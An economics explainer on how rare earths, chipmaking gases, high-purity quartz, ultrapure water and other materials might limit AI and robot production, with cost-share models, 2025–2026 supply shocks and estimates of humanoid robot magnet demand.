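# Rare metals, chip materials and water as limits on AI and robotics

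## What chips and robots are made from

Artificial intelligence runs on computer chips, and robots move by electric motors. Making these chips and motors requires magnets containing rare earth metals, gases extracted from the air or from natural gas, metals recovered in traces from the ores of other metals, and extremely pure water. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), an economics paper on AI's supply chain, describes a stack in which models need computing power, computing power needs chips, and chips need electricity and refined minerals. Robots also need motors, and therefore magnets.

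A shortage of one of these inputs could slow the building of AI and robots, but "shortage" can mean four different things. The world may run out of a material. Buyers may have to pay more for it. They may have to wait, perhaps for years, while somebody builds a mine, a refinery or a gas plant. Or a government, a war or an accident may cut off some buyers but not others. Telling which of these applies to a material takes some knowledge of how it gets from the ground into the product.

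### From ore to a robot joint

The rare earths are seventeen metals: the fifteen lanthanides, which share a row near the bottom of the periodic table, plus scandium and yttrium. Despite their name, they are relatively abundant in the earth's crust, although deposits rich enough to mine are less common than for most other minerals, according to *Rare Earths* (Johnston, 2026), a chapter of the US Geological Survey's annual minerals review. Separating the metals after mining is harder than finding rich deposits. The International Energy Agency's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront* explains that they seldom occur in pure form and are hard to separate because they are chemically similar. In solution, nearly all of them carry the same electric charge and differ only slightly in size, so a chemical that binds one binds its neighbours almost as well.

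Rare earths come from several kinds of deposit. Miners dig bastnaesite, a hard-rock mineral, at Mountain Pass in California, while producers in the southeastern United States recover monazite from heavy mineral sands. In ion-adsorption clays, the metals are loosely bound to the surface of clay particles, and miners usually leach them out in place with a chemical solution. Operators crush and mill hard-rock ore to free the mineral grains, then discard most of the rest. This leaves a concentrate in which all the deposit's rare earths are still mixed together. Chemical treatment dissolves them and removes impurities, including the radioactive thorium and uranium often found in the same ores.

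The rare earths are then separated from one another, usually by solvent extraction. Operators stir the watery solution with an oily liquid containing a reagent that binds some rare earths slightly more strongly than others, then let the two liquids settle apart. One round barely changes the mixture, so a plant repeats the step through long rows of tanks, often hundreds, until each stream contains almost entirely one element or one useful pair. The plant then turns that element or pair into an oxide powder.

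The oxides differ widely in price. Johnston's average prices for 2025 range from $1.00 a kilogram for lanthanum oxide and $1.71 for cerium oxide to $69 for neodymium-praseodymium (NdPr) oxide. The companion chapter, *Rare Earths (Heavy)* (Johnston, 2026), gives $239 for dysprosium oxide and $1,010 for terbium oxide. A company cannot mine only the expensive elements, because cerium and lanthanum come out of the ground with the magnet metals. The IEA warns that without enough buyers for these two, producing the valuable elements may not be profitable.

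Neodymium and praseodymium are light rare earths, which have lower atomic numbers, while dysprosium and terbium are heavy rare earths. The heavy ones are less abundant, but some ores, notably ion-adsorption clays, hold more of them than usual. Johnston counts the seven elements from terbium to lutetium as heavy. Yttrium is usually grouped with them because of its chemistry, though its atoms are much lighter. The boundary is a convention, and the IEA applies "heavy" to all seven elements that China placed under export control in April 2025, including samarium, gadolinium and scandium, which are not on Johnston's list.

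To make a magnet, a manufacturer first turns rare earth oxide into metal, usually by passing an electric current through molten salt. Next, it melts the metal with iron and a little boron, cools the melt quickly into thin flakes, and grinds them into a fine powder. A press compacts the powder inside a magnetic field, which lines up the grains, and a furnace fuses them into a solid block. The manufacturer then cuts, coats and magnetises the block to make a neodymium-iron-boron (NdFeB) magnet, the strongest type in commercial use. Permanent magnets account for about 95% of rare earth consumption by value, according to the IEA.

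A permanent magnet keeps its field even when another field opposes it, and all the strong ones known so far contain rare earths, according to *Manufacturing Processes for Permanent Magnets*, an article in the metallurgy journal *JOM*. Magnets in a motor must continually withstand an opposing field, because current in the motor's copper coils creates a field that pushes against them to turn the shaft. In a robot joint, the motor usually drives a set of gears, and engineers call the whole assembly an actuator.

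Magnets lose their resistance to opposing magnetic fields when they get hot. *The Robot Boom Has a Magnet Problem*, by Emerson Alden of the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, describes the trade-off between strength and heat tolerance. NdPr makes up more than a quarter of the weight of most NdFeB magnets and supplies the magnetic force. Replacing some of it with dysprosium or terbium, which together make up under 5% in most cases, weakens the magnet but lets it work at higher temperatures. Terbium gives the same protection as dysprosium at two-fifths of the weight. In one line of motors designed for uses that include robot joints, the coils can reach 155 °C, although the magnets stay cooler. Robot makers do not disclose which magnet grades they buy, so Alden assumes grades rated for 120 to 150 °C. More gearing lets a smaller motor do the same work, which is one reason estimates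 for a humanoid robot range from 2 to 4.5 kilograms of magnet.

### From quartz to a chip

Chips are made from silicon, one of the most common elements on Earth. Smelters make silicon metal from quartzite and similar rocks, and *Silicon* (Schnebele, 2026) describes these resources as adequate for many decades in most producing countries. Chemical plants refine a small part of the metal into extremely pure polysilicon. Wafer makers melt the polysilicon in a crucible, draw out a single large crystal and saw it into thin discs.

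The crucible that holds the molten silicon is made of a less common material, fused quartz, and any impurity in it can pass into the melt. Goodin (2026), in *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)*, puts the purity of the quartz from around Spruce Pine, North Carolina, above 99.999%. In April 2025 China announced more than 35 million tonnes of high-purity quartz reserves, but early tests reportedly reached only 99.995% to 99.998%, a grade that would be of little use to crucible makers.

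The wafers go to a fab, a factory that builds chips on them. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025), a German assessment, reports that wafer processing alone takes more than 1,000 steps, about 300 chemicals and over 50 types of equipment. Many of these steps are repeated for each layer of the chip. The fab lays down a thin film, prints a pattern over it, removes the parts of the film that the pattern leaves bare, cleans the wafer, and starts on the next layer.

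Deposition lays down the film. In a common version, gases flow into a heated chamber and react on the wafer, leaving a solid. Tungsten hexafluoride gas supplies tungsten this way, filling the tiny vertical holes that connect the transistors to the wiring above them. Germanium can be supplied as germane gas, which is used in certain types of semiconductor, according to *Germanium* (Tolcin, 2026).

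In lithography, the printing step, the fab coats the wafer with a light-sensitive layer and projects a pattern onto it. A developing liquid then washes away either the exposed or the unexposed areas. Many lithography machines get their light from lasers filled mainly with neon, plus a little fluorine and either argon or krypton. *Helium and Rare Gases* (Goodin, 2026) estimates that semiconductors accounted for 32% of the neon and 67% of the krypton used in the US in 2025.

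Etching cuts the pattern into the film. An electric field turns gases containing fluorine into a plasma, a reactive mixture of charged particles, which removes any film that the remaining coating does not protect. The plasma would also attack the chamber, so toolmakers line exposed parts with yttrium oxide, which resists it. Helium flows through the narrow gap between the wafer and its holder and carries heat away.

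Fabs rinse the wafer between steps because a stray particle or a trace of metal can ruin a circuit. Tap water would add more contamination than it removed, so they use ultrapure water, which has less than one part per billion of organic matter and so few dissolved ions that it barely conducts electricity; the most advanced chips also require control of particles smaller than 10 nanometres, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *How Semiconductor Fabs Use Water*. Schön and colleagues cite a figure of up to 38 million litres of water a day for a single large fab. Fabs treat and reuse much of this water.

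Chipmaking uses helium, neon and rinse water that don't end up in the chip, so a list of the materials in a finished computer omits some of the most important inputs, though it does give a sense of scale. Schön and colleagues describe a standard server that weighs 15.8 kilograms, of which more than 12 kilograms is iron and its alloys. It also contains 1.4 kilograms of aluminium, 1 kilogram of copper, 10 grams of tungsten, 0.3 grams of tantalum, and between 0.7 and 5 grams of rare earths in the magnets of its hard disks. Makers of AI servers keep their designs private, but the evidence suggests that these machines need more copper and aluminium, and that their cooling systems often also contain rare earth magnets.

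Manufacturers use gallium arsenide or gallium nitride instead of plain silicon for some circuits and for many lasers and light-emitting diodes.

### Reserves, resources and by-products

Geologists distinguish between resources and reserves. USGS's *Mineral Commodity Summaries 2026* (2026) defines a resource as a concentration of material that somebody could extract economically now or might be able to later. Reserves are the part that "could be economically extracted or produced at the time of determination". The Congressional Research Service (2026) calls reserves the "working inventory" of mining companies. The two figures can differ widely. Canada, for example, has more than 14 million tonnes of measured and indicated rare earth resources but reserves of 830,000 tonnes, and it currently has no mine output.

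Reserve estimates also change without any physical change in the deposits. In May 2026, the USGS cut its estimate for Brazil from 21 million to 11 million tonnes and the world total from over 85 million to over 75 million (*Revision History for U.S. Geological Survey Mineral Commodity Summaries 2026*, 2026). Australia's reserves would fall from 6.3 million to 3.3 million tonnes under the stricter code that its listed companies must follow.

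At the 2025 rate of mining, the 75 million tonnes of rare earth reserves would last about 190 years. *Tungsten* (Saloum, 2026) lists tungsten reserves of more than 4.7 million tonnes, which would last about 55 years at the 2025 rate. Neither figure predicts when the metals will run out, because higher prices, new surveys and better methods turn resources into reserves, while growing demand uses them up faster. Rare earth output rose from 64,500 tonnes in 1994 to 390,000 in 2025. The rare earth total also combines cheap cerium with scarce dysprosium, so it is a poor measure of the supply of metals that magnets need. Still, these figures don't suggest that the world will run out soon.

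Reserve figures mean little for some materials, such as gallium, that producers recover as by-products of making something else. Bauxite, the ore of aluminium, contains on average 50 grams of gallium per tonne, far too little to justify mining it for gallium alone. Schnebele (2026), in *Gallium*, estimates that the world's bauxite resources hold more than a million tonnes of gallium, enough for over a thousand years at current output. Supply is limited by how much bauxite the aluminium industry processes and how many of its refineries are equipped to recover the gallium. Most helium likewise comes from natural gas fields, and germanium from zinc ores and some lignite, a soft brown coal.

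### World output, and who can get it

The table gives estimated world output for 2025. The yttrium figure comes from *Yttrium* (Johnston, 2026). Some entries are rough because China published no rare earth mining quotas for 2025 and many germanium producers do not report their output.

| Material | Use in chips or robots | World output, 2025 | Leading producer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare earths (as oxide) | Magnets in motors and hard disks | 390,000 tonnes | China, 270,000 tonnes | Johnston |
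| Yttrium (as oxide) | Linings of etching chambers | 10,000–15,000 tonnes | China | Johnston |
| Silicon metal | Wafers, after further refining | 4.6 million tonnes, without the US | China, 4.0 million tonnes | Schnebele |
| High-purity quartz | Crucibles for melting silicon | No world figure | United States, about 100,000 tonnes | Goodin |
| Tungsten | Vertical connections in chips | 85,000 tonnes | China, 67,000 tonnes | Saloum |
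| Gallium | Non-silicon circuits and lasers | 900 tonnes | China, 99% | Schnebele |
| Germanium | Some chips; optical fibre | No world figure | China | Tolcin |
| Helium | Cooling wafers during processing | 190 million cubic metres | United States, 81 million cubic metres | Goodin |
| Neon | Lithography lasers | 800 million litres | No full country breakdown | Goodin |

Chipmakers buy only a small share of several of these materials. In the United States about 60% of tungsten goes into hard parts for cutting and drilling, and most silicon metal goes to makers of aluminium alloys and silicones. Only part of the tonnage in the rare earth row can be used in magnets. Alden puts 2024 sales at about 87,000 tonnes of NdPr, 2,700 tonnes of dysprosium and 800 tonnes of terbium.

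If the world's producers together cannot meet demand for a material, buyers everywhere face higher prices or a wait, and relief has to come from new supply, recycling or substitutes. A country can also run short while the world as a whole has plenty, and world totals do not show this. By Alden's figures, ten million humanoid robots a year would need about 9,000 tonnes of NdPr, roughly a tenth of what the world sold in 2024, but refineries outside China produce only about 7,800 tonnes a year. Carmakers and other industries want that metal too. So the robot programme looks manageable for the world as a whole but out of reach for a group of countries that cannot buy from China.

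Geology explains little of this gap. Akimitsu found that, for every mineral with reported reserves, supply is least concentrated in the ground and most concentrated at the refinery. For the magnet rare earths, the IEA puts China's 2024 share at 60% of mining and 91% of refining. Refineries can be built elsewhere, though this takes money and time, so a national limit of this kind can ease without new ore discoveries.

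A chip fab depends on its own city or river basin for the water it uses to rinse wafers, since water for this purpose is not shipped across oceans. In central Arizona, where the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC has a site in north Phoenix, water providers must show that they already hold enough water for long-term growth before construction can begin. A city adviser told Semiconductor Engineering that Phoenix had done so for the fab and the surrounding development over a 100-year build-out.

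## When a scarce material limits output

A bottleneck is an input whose limited supply holds down total output even when the other inputs are plentiful. Magnets are a bottleneck for robots if a manufacturer with unlimited labour, money, steel and electricity, but a fixed supply of magnets, would reach a level of output it could not exceed. That level is the limit magnets impose. If the manufacturer could keep raising output, perhaps by using motors that need less magnet material, magnets would add expense and difficulty but would not be a bottleneck.

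The test is easier to apply with a small change, such as giving the manufacturer 1% more magnets and nothing else. If output rises by almost 1%, magnets are nearly all that is limiting it. If output rises by only 0.01%, something else is limiting it. The answer can change as an industry grows. Magnets might matter little to an industry making thousands of robots but still prevent it from making billions.

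### Four kinds of shortage

A material is depleted when the remaining ore is too poor or too deep to mine at a price buyers would pay. Output then falls permanently, and users have to rely on recycling and substitutes. Prices would probably climb for decades beforehand, as miners moved to worse deposits, but prices are a poor guide to how close depletion is. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) retells the bet that the economist Julian Simon made with the biologist Paul Ehrlich in 1980 on the future prices of five metals, including tungsten. Simon won because all five were cheaper in 1990 after inflation. The investor Jeremy Grantham later pointed out that Simon would have lost on four of the five if the bet had run until 2011.

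In a simple price rise, anyone willing to pay can still buy the material. Output of the finished product falls only by the amount that customers stop buying at the higher price. The rise may last a few months if a burst of stockpiling caused it, or indefinitely if every new mine costs more to run than the old ones.

Slow capacity growth can also limit how fast output grows. The ore is in the ground and buyers have the money, but nobody has built the mine or the refinery. Suppose magnet supply grows by 8% a year and robot makers use 3% less magnet material in each robot every year (both figures are assumptions). If their share of the world's magnets stays the same, they can make about 11% more robots each year, even if orders grow faster. According to Akimitsu, it usually takes a decade or more to go from discovering a deposit to mining it, including four to five years for construction. An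 analyst told S&P Global in January 2026 that no notable new source of heavy rare earths was due before 2027.

A cutoff stops deliveries to particular buyers, whatever they offer to pay, so one factory's output can drop to zero while its competitors carry on. After China introduced export licences for some rare earths in April 2025, Ford ran short of magnets and idled its Explorer plant in Chicago for a week, according to Fortune (2025). A factory that holds 90 days' worth of a material can run at full output for 90 days after losing all its deliveries, or for 270 days after losing a third of them. The cutoff lasts until the ban is lifted, the war ends or the repairs are finished. In the 2025 case, trade later recovered, according to the IEA's *New projects, partnerships and policies are needed to address supply chain risks*.

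One event can cause several of these problems. An export ban cuts off buyers in one country, who then bid up the price of what other countries produce. The high price leads companies to plan new refineries, but buyers wait years for them to be built.

### Why a high price does little harm

How much a material's price matters to a manufacturer depends on its cost share, the fraction of the product's cost that goes on that material. Write C for the cost of making one unit, p for the price of the material and x for the quantity in each unit. The cost share is then θ = px/C. If p rises by 1% and the manufacturer changes nothing, its spending on the material rises by 1% and its total cost by θ%. It could also change the design to use less of the material, but for a small price rise this saves almost nothing, because the manufacturer had already chosen the cheapest design at nearly the same price.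 Akimitsu writes the result as an elasticity, the percentage change in cost for each 1% change in price:

∂ ln C / ∂ ln p = θ

Assume a robot costs $25,000 to build and contains 3.5 kilograms of magnets at $80 a kilogram. The magnets cost $280, or about 1.1% of the total. If their price rises tenfold, they cost $2,800, and the robot costs about 10% more. The magnet price would have to rise about ninetyfold to double the cost of the robot.

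For a price change this large, calculating the new cost directly is safer than applying the elasticity, because the magnets' share of the cost grows with their price. After the tenfold rise, magnets make up about 10% of the robot's cost. This calculation probably overstates the cost increase, because it assumes that nobody redesigns a motor when magnets cost $800 a kilogram. Rare earths also account for only part of the price of a finished magnet, so a tenfold rise in the price of the metals alone would add less than 10% to the robot's cost.

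Even a 10% increase in the cost of making a robot could put off some customers. If the maker passed on the whole increase, and each 1% rise in price reduced sales by 2%, it would sell about 17% fewer robots than otherwise. But if robots were also getting 10% cheaper to make each year, the expensive magnets would set the industry back by about one year.

The effect is even smaller for chips. Akimitsu describes gallium as a negligible part of a finished chip's cost, since most of the value comes from design and fabrication.

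The same reasoning works for a whole economy. Hulten's theorem (1978) holds that a small fall in one industry's productivity reduces GDP in proportion to what the economy spends on that industry's output. Elliott and Jackson (2025), in *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks*, apply it to integrated circuits, a market of about $500 billion a year. If making circuits became 5% less productive, the long-run loss would be about $25 billion, because the economy would devote roughly 5% more resources to making them and production would otherwise continue as before.

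### What happens when the material is missing

In the short run nobody can make up the shortfall by spending more, so Elliott and Jackson assume that if 5% of the circuits fail to arrive, manufacturers lose 5% of the output of everything that contains them. They value those goods at about $5 trillion, so the loss is $250 billion, ten times the long-run figure. The short-run loss is larger because it depends on the value of everything made with the input, while the long-run loss depends on what the input costs. They quote the economist Larry Summers on the same point: electricity is only about 4% of the economy, yet nobody would expect an economy that lost 80% of its electricity to shrink by just 3%.

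Estimates of the damage from a rare earth cutoff often start from the value of the goods that contain the material. The IEA calculates that full enforcement of China's export controls would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk, but this is not a forecast of lost output. *Macroeconomic Effects of Rare Earths Supply Chain Disruptions* (Bogmans, Jerez-Osses and colleagues, 2026), an International Monetary Fund working paper, criticizes standard "value added at risk" figures for leaving out the links between industries, which can spread a loss, and firms' ability to reallocate inputs, which can reduce it.

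A production function, a formula that relates inputs to output, makes it possible to compare an expensive material with a missing one. Let M be the amount of the scarce material and X the amount of everything else, in units such that one of each yields one unit of output, Y:

Y = (0.99 X^r + 0.01 M^r)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/s

The 0.01 gives the material a cost share of 1% at the starting point, close to the magnets' share of the robot's cost. The letter s is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily other inputs can replace the material. At s = 0, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like cars and steering wheels. At s = 1 or more, enough of the other inputs can always make up for a limited supply of the material, so output has no ceiling.

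Whenever s is between 0 and 1, output has a ceiling if M stays at 1. Because r is negative, X^r shrinks towards zero as X grows without limit, and output approaches 0.01^(1/r), which equals 100^(s/(1−s)). With s = 0.5, r is −1 and the ceiling is 100 times the starting output. With s = 0.2, r is −4 and the ceiling is only about 3.2 times the starting output. With fixed proportions, the ceiling equals the starting output, so output cannot grow. The material starts with the same 1% cost share in each case, so the cost share alone does not determine the ceiling.

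The table also covers the opposite case, a cutoff. Its last three columns hold the other inputs at 1 and reduce the material.

| Elasticity of substitution (s) | Ceiling on output as other inputs grow (start = 1) | Output after losing 50% of the material | After losing 90% | After losing 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10^18, in effect none | 99% | 97% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 99% | 92% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 3.2 | 97% | 32% | 3% |
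| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 50% | 10% | 1% |

Losing half the material reduces output only slightly unless substitution is almost impossible. With s = 0.2, losing half barely affects output, but losing 90% cuts it by two-thirds. Losing all of the material stops production in every row.

A material's cost share can also change greatly as it becomes scarce. With s = 0.5 and M held at 1, 11 times as much of everything else gives ten times the output. By then the material's price, measured in units of output, has risen a hundredfold, and its cost share has gone from 1% to 10%. Fifty times the output takes 99 times as much of everything else, and the material's share is then 50%. At that point 1% more of the material raises output by 0.5%, compared with 0.01% at the start. A small cost share is therefore good evidence that a material is not limiting output now, provided buyers can get it at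 the going price, but much weaker evidence that it would not limit an industry a hundred times larger.

Hulten's theorem is a poor guide to large shocks for the same reason. *The Macroeconomic Cost of Network Impedance* (2026) cites work by the economists David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi, who showed that a shock's effects stop being proportional when the elasticity of substitution differs from one.

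*Macroeconomic Risks from Maritime Trade Disruptions* (2026) collects estimates and model settings, ranging from 0.4 to 0.9, for how far labour and capital can stand in for the whole bundle of goods that firms buy. In the formula above, 0.4 would give a ceiling of about 22 and 0.9 no practical ceiling. Because these values describe the whole bundle, they are only a loose guide to which row of the table is realistic for a single metal or gas. Some materials have close substitutes, but others, such as the helium that cools wafers during etching, have none in current processes.

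Elliott and Jackson cite evidence that firms can hardly replace one input with another within a quarter, but can do so to some extent within a year. A material might therefore start near the bottom of the table in the first weeks of a shortage and move up as engineers redesign products and buyers find new suppliers.

They also argue that a low elasticity cannot adequately describe those first weeks. In most economic models, even short-run ones, prices adjust immediately and scarce goods go to whoever values them most. In their version of the short run, contracts fix both prices and suppliers, so every customer loses the same percentage of its deliveries. During the chip shortage that followed the outbreak of COVID-19, carmakers lost production because they lacked chips that can cost a few cents each. If prices had adjusted, the shortage would have fallen on products such as cheap toys instead.

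### Outbidding other users

When prices do adjust, buyers who spend a small share of their costs on the material have an advantage. The robot maker in the example could pay ten times the old price for magnets, and its costs would rise by 10%. For a manufacturer whose magnets make up a fifth of its costs, the same increase would nearly triple the cost of its product. At that price, it would have to switch to weaker magnets or stop production, which would leave more magnets for the robot maker.

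How much more of a scarce material an industry can get by outbidding other buyers depends on how much those buyers use. An industry that buys a quarter of the world's supply could, in principle, keep all its factories running after the world lost three-quarters of that supply. In normal times, it could quadruple its purchases without new mines. An industry that already buys 80% can increase its purchases by only a quarter before it uses the entire supply. A young industry can therefore grow for a while by outbidding others, but if it succeeds, it will eventually use the whole supply and have to wait for new capacity.

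The effect of a shortage also depends on who else uses the input. Elliott and Jackson find that flexible prices reduce the damage most when the goods made from a scarce input differ widely in value. If the input goes into only one kind of final good and every producer of the input suffers the same shock, flexible prices do not help at all. The price can also rise a lot if the input is a small share of every remaining user's costs and none of them has a substitute, because they have little reason to buy less.

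The helium shortage of 2026 is a partial test of whether a scarce material limits output. The war with Iran removed roughly a third of the world's supply, but chip production continued, according to Petroni and Orru's *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers* (June 2026). Chip companies use about a quarter of all helium, and a supply chain specialist at Moody's told Petroni and Orru that the companies' margins let them "outbid nearly all other users". Physics Today's *Helium users brace as shortages begin* (2026) describes shortages among other users, including university laboratories with half their usual allotment, one of them paying double, and a Boston imaging centre whose supplier could provide no liquid helium. In November, when about 30% of supply was still missing, a chemist told Marketplace that she had not heard of any company shutting a plant (*Can chip manufacturers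 find an alternative to helium?*, 2026).

Chipmakers kept their helium only partly because they could pay more. Chan (2026), in *Iran war cut off helium from Qatar*, reports that spot sales, where buyers can bid against one another, normally make up only about 2% of the helium market. Most helium is sold under long-term contracts, and in a shortage suppliers favour uses they consider important, including chips and medical scanners. Chipmakers also had stocks of helium. The episode shows that an industry with a valuable product can keep its supply while others lose theirs, but not that bidding alone would have been enough.

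Bidding is easier to see in the market for memory chips, which both AI companies and consumer electronics makers need. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) described the two groups competing for shrinking supplies as prices rose sharply, while Chinese smartphone makers warned of higher phone prices.

Akimitsu concludes that the threat from a mineral in computer hardware is "its availability rather than its price". The cost-share result supports this for a price rise alone. But availability and price are hard to separate in an open market, because a company that can afford a very high price can usually outbid those that cannot. The claim fits best where a company cannot get the material from other users by paying more.

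Yttrium comes close to such a case. China exported 333 tonnes of yttrium products to the United States in the eight months before its April 2025 controls and 17 tonnes in the eight months after, according to the Taipei Times (2026). By February 2026 the price was about 69 times its level a year earlier, yet two North American companies that use yttrium in heat-resistant coatings still had to pause production. Some American chipmakers had bought scandium, another rare earth, through suppliers in third countries, but China requires applicants for an export licence to declare the end user, and buyers cannot avoid that rule by offering a higher price.

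Even so, neither jet engine nor chip production had fallen by then. One of the coating companies was turning away smaller and foreign customers to keep its yttrium for larger ones, including some engine makers. Important buyers were again getting priority, this time further down the supply chain and from a shrinking stock.

When a material is a small share of its buyers' costs, a country that stops selling it gives up little revenue, while the buyers may lose the output of entire factories. Elliott and Jackson define one country's power over another as the ratio of the damage it inflicts to the damage it suffers, and they use China's rare earth and magnet industry as their example.

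## How much rare earth a robot boom would need

A humanoid robot contains more than twice as much magnet material as the average electric car, but slightly less of the scarce heavy rare earths. A robot boom would therefore strain supplies of neodymium and praseodymium more, relative to heavy rare earths, than the growth of electric cars does. The severity of that strain depends mostly on how many robots companies build, and forecasts of that number differ more than a hundredfold.

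### One robot

Alden multiplies the weight of magnet in a robot by the amount of each metal in a kilogram of magnet. The high end of the 2 to 4.5 kilogram range comes from designs common in China that use bigger motors and few gears. SMM's *March Pr-Nd Drop Likely Due to Weak Demand Outlook* (2026), from the price service Shanghai Metals Market, uses 2.55 kilograms for humanoids and other high-end robots. Argus' *US' Tesla to advance humanoid robot production* (2026) gives 3.5 to 4 kilograms, which it attributes to unnamed "industry estimates". Nikolic, of the commodity consultancy CRU, allows 1 to 2 kilograms of rare earths per robot, which would mean roughly 3 to 7 kilograms of magnet. If the other sources draw on the same industry estimates as Argus, their broad agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

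The metal content depends on the magnet's heat grade. Grades run from N, the standard one, through M, H, SH, UH and EH to AH, the most heat-resistant. The grades used in robots are undisclosed, so Alden assumes an even split between H and SH and takes their composition from a 2022 US Department of Energy report. The department notes that manufacturers can often halve the dysprosium in a given grade, so Alden halves it and replaces the missing weight with NdPr.

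| Magnet grade | Rated up to | Dysprosium per kg of magnet | NdPr per kg | Dysprosium after halving | NdPr after halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 120 °C | 28 g | 272 g | 14 g | 286 g |
| SH | 150 °C | 42 g | 258 g | 21 g | 279 g |
| Even mix | – | 35 g | 265 g | 17.5 g | 282.5 g |

At 17.5 grams of dysprosium per kilogram of magnet, a robot with 2 kilograms of magnets contains 35 grams of dysprosium, and one with 4.5 kilograms contains 79 grams. By the same calculation, they contain 0.57 and 1.3 kilograms of NdPr. A robot in the middle of the range, with 3.25 kilograms of magnets, has 57 grams of dysprosium and 0.92 kilograms of NdPr. At the USGS's average oxide prices for 2025, these rare earths would cost about $90.

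The dysprosium figure is much less certain than the NdPr figure. Alden calculates that using magnets one grade higher or lower on average would change the heavy rare earth content by up to 50%. If robot makers bought magnets made without thrifting, the heavy rare earth content would double. Neither change would affect NdPr much, since even magnets made without thrifting contain only about 6% less of it. The evidence for the assumed grades is also thin, because it comes from the temperature limits of one manufacturer's motors. A robot that lifts boxes all day in a hot warehouse may well need higher-grade magnets than one that greets visitors in a shop.

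### From one million robots to a billion

To compare these amounts with world supply, Alden adds dysprosium and terbium, counting each kilogram of terbium as 2.5 kilograms of dysprosium. By this measure, 2024 sales of the two metals equalled about 4,700 tonnes of dysprosium, compared with 87,000 tonnes of NdPr. The table assumes 3.25 kilograms of magnet in each robot.

| Humanoids built per year | NdPr needed | Compared with 2024 NdPr sales | Heavy rare earths needed (as dysprosium) | Compared with 2024 heavy sales |
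|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 million | 1,300 t | 1.5% | 80 t | 1.7% |
| 6.5 million | 6,000 t | 7% | 370 t | 8% |
| 10 million | 9,200 t | 11% | 570 t | 12% |
| 100 million | 92,000 t | 106% | 5,700 t | 121% |
| 1 billion | 920,000 t | 11 times | 57,000 t | 12 times |

For ten million robots, the NdPr share rises from 6% to 15% and the heavy share from 7% to 17% as the magnet weight per robot increases from 2 to 4.5 kilograms. An error of one grade in either direction would widen the heavy range to roughly 4% to 25%. An industry able to outbid others could probably obtain even the highest amount, though other users would notice the reduced supply.

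Building about 83 million humanoids a year would take all the heavy rare earths sold in 2024, and building about 95 million would take all the NdPr. These limits are so close that which one comes first depends on the magnet grade, which is unknown. With magnets one grade less heat-resistant, robot makers could run out of NdPr well before dysprosium.

### Electric cars as a yardstick

Carmakers already buy magnets on the scale that the larger robot forecasts imply. Alden counts 21 million electric cars sold in 2025, including plug-in hybrids, and 19.4 million permanent-magnet motors in them. These motors contained about 30,100 tonnes of NdFeB magnet, or 1.4 kilograms per car. The average is low partly because a third of fully electric cars use motors without these magnets.

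Car motors run hotter than robot joints, so their magnets are usually the top grades, EH or AH. Even after manufacturers have cut back on heavy rare earths, these make up 4.25% to 5.5% of the magnets' weight, compared with 1.75% in Alden's robot. One car therefore needs as much heavy rare earth as 1.2 robots, even though it contains less than half as much magnet material as one robot. The 2025 fleet used about 1,470 tonnes in dysprosium equivalents, which is 31% of the 2024 supply and enough for about 26 million humanoids.

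If rare earths make up about 30% of a car magnet, as in the grades Alden uses for robots, the 2025 cars contained roughly 7,600 tonnes of the light rare earths neodymium and praseodymium (NdPr), enough for only about 8 million humanoids. Ten million robots a year would therefore add more NdPr demand than today's electric cars do, but less than half as much heavy rare earth demand.

Alden's total for cars may be too low. In Argus' mid-2025 article *China's NdFeB output capacity to grow on strong demand*, market participants forecast that electric vehicles would use more than 60,000 tonnes of magnets that year, twice Alden's figure. Part of the gap may come from magnets in steering, pumps and other small motors, since Alden counts only the motors that drive the wheels. If the total is higher, the car industry's magnet use would match that of more robots, but the amount of metal each robot needs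 would not change.

### Robots on sale today

Current humanoid production is tiny by comparison. The research firm Omdia counted more than 13,000 humanoids shipped in 2025 (Fortune, 2026), and Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives a somewhat higher number for installations.

Counts for 2026 disagree more. Counterpoint Research (2026) recorded over 22,000 shipments in the first half of the year. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) compares that with 19,100 from Smart Analytics Global and more than 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance, which counted only Chinese vendors. Another Chinese industry body put China's shipments above 40,000 (Tao and Zhang, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, 2026). The counts probably use different definitions of a humanoid. Counterpoint has since counted more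 than 38,000 shipments for the first nine months, including more than 16,000 in the third quarter (东方财富网, *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台*, 2026).

At 3.25 kilograms of magnet each, 38,000 robots contain about 125 tonnes of magnet, including about 35 tonnes of NdPr, or 0.04% of the NdPr sold in 2024. If the highest count is right and China ships 80,000 this year, the share is still below 0.1%. Export licences for magnets also affect few of these robots, because Chinese makers shipped more than 97% of humanoid robots worldwide in the first half of the year (TechNode, *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments*, 2026). The American companies Tesla and Figure AI each shipped a few hundred or fewer in 2025.

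In a mid-2025 article, Argus put magnet demand from humanoids at "below 35t currently" and, in the same sentence, output at 50,000 to 100,000 robots in 2026. These figures are for different years. Argus expects 890,000 robots to need 3,200 tonnes in 2030, or 3.6 kilograms each. At that rate, 35 tonnes is enough for about 10,000 robots, which roughly fits 2025 production, and 50,000 to 100,000 robots would need 180 to 360 tonnes.

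Industrial robots, the jointed arms that weld and move parts in factories, each use far more magnet than humanoids do. SMM estimates about 20 kilograms per robot and projects that China will make 868,200 robots in 2026, using 18,312 tonnes of magnet. Those totals work out to about 21 kilograms per robot, down from about 22 in 2025. SMM projects that magnet demand will grow by 9% while robot output grows by 15%, because manufacturers are redesigning motors to save money and protect themselves against volatile rare earth prices. The decline in magnet per robot is consistent with that explanation.

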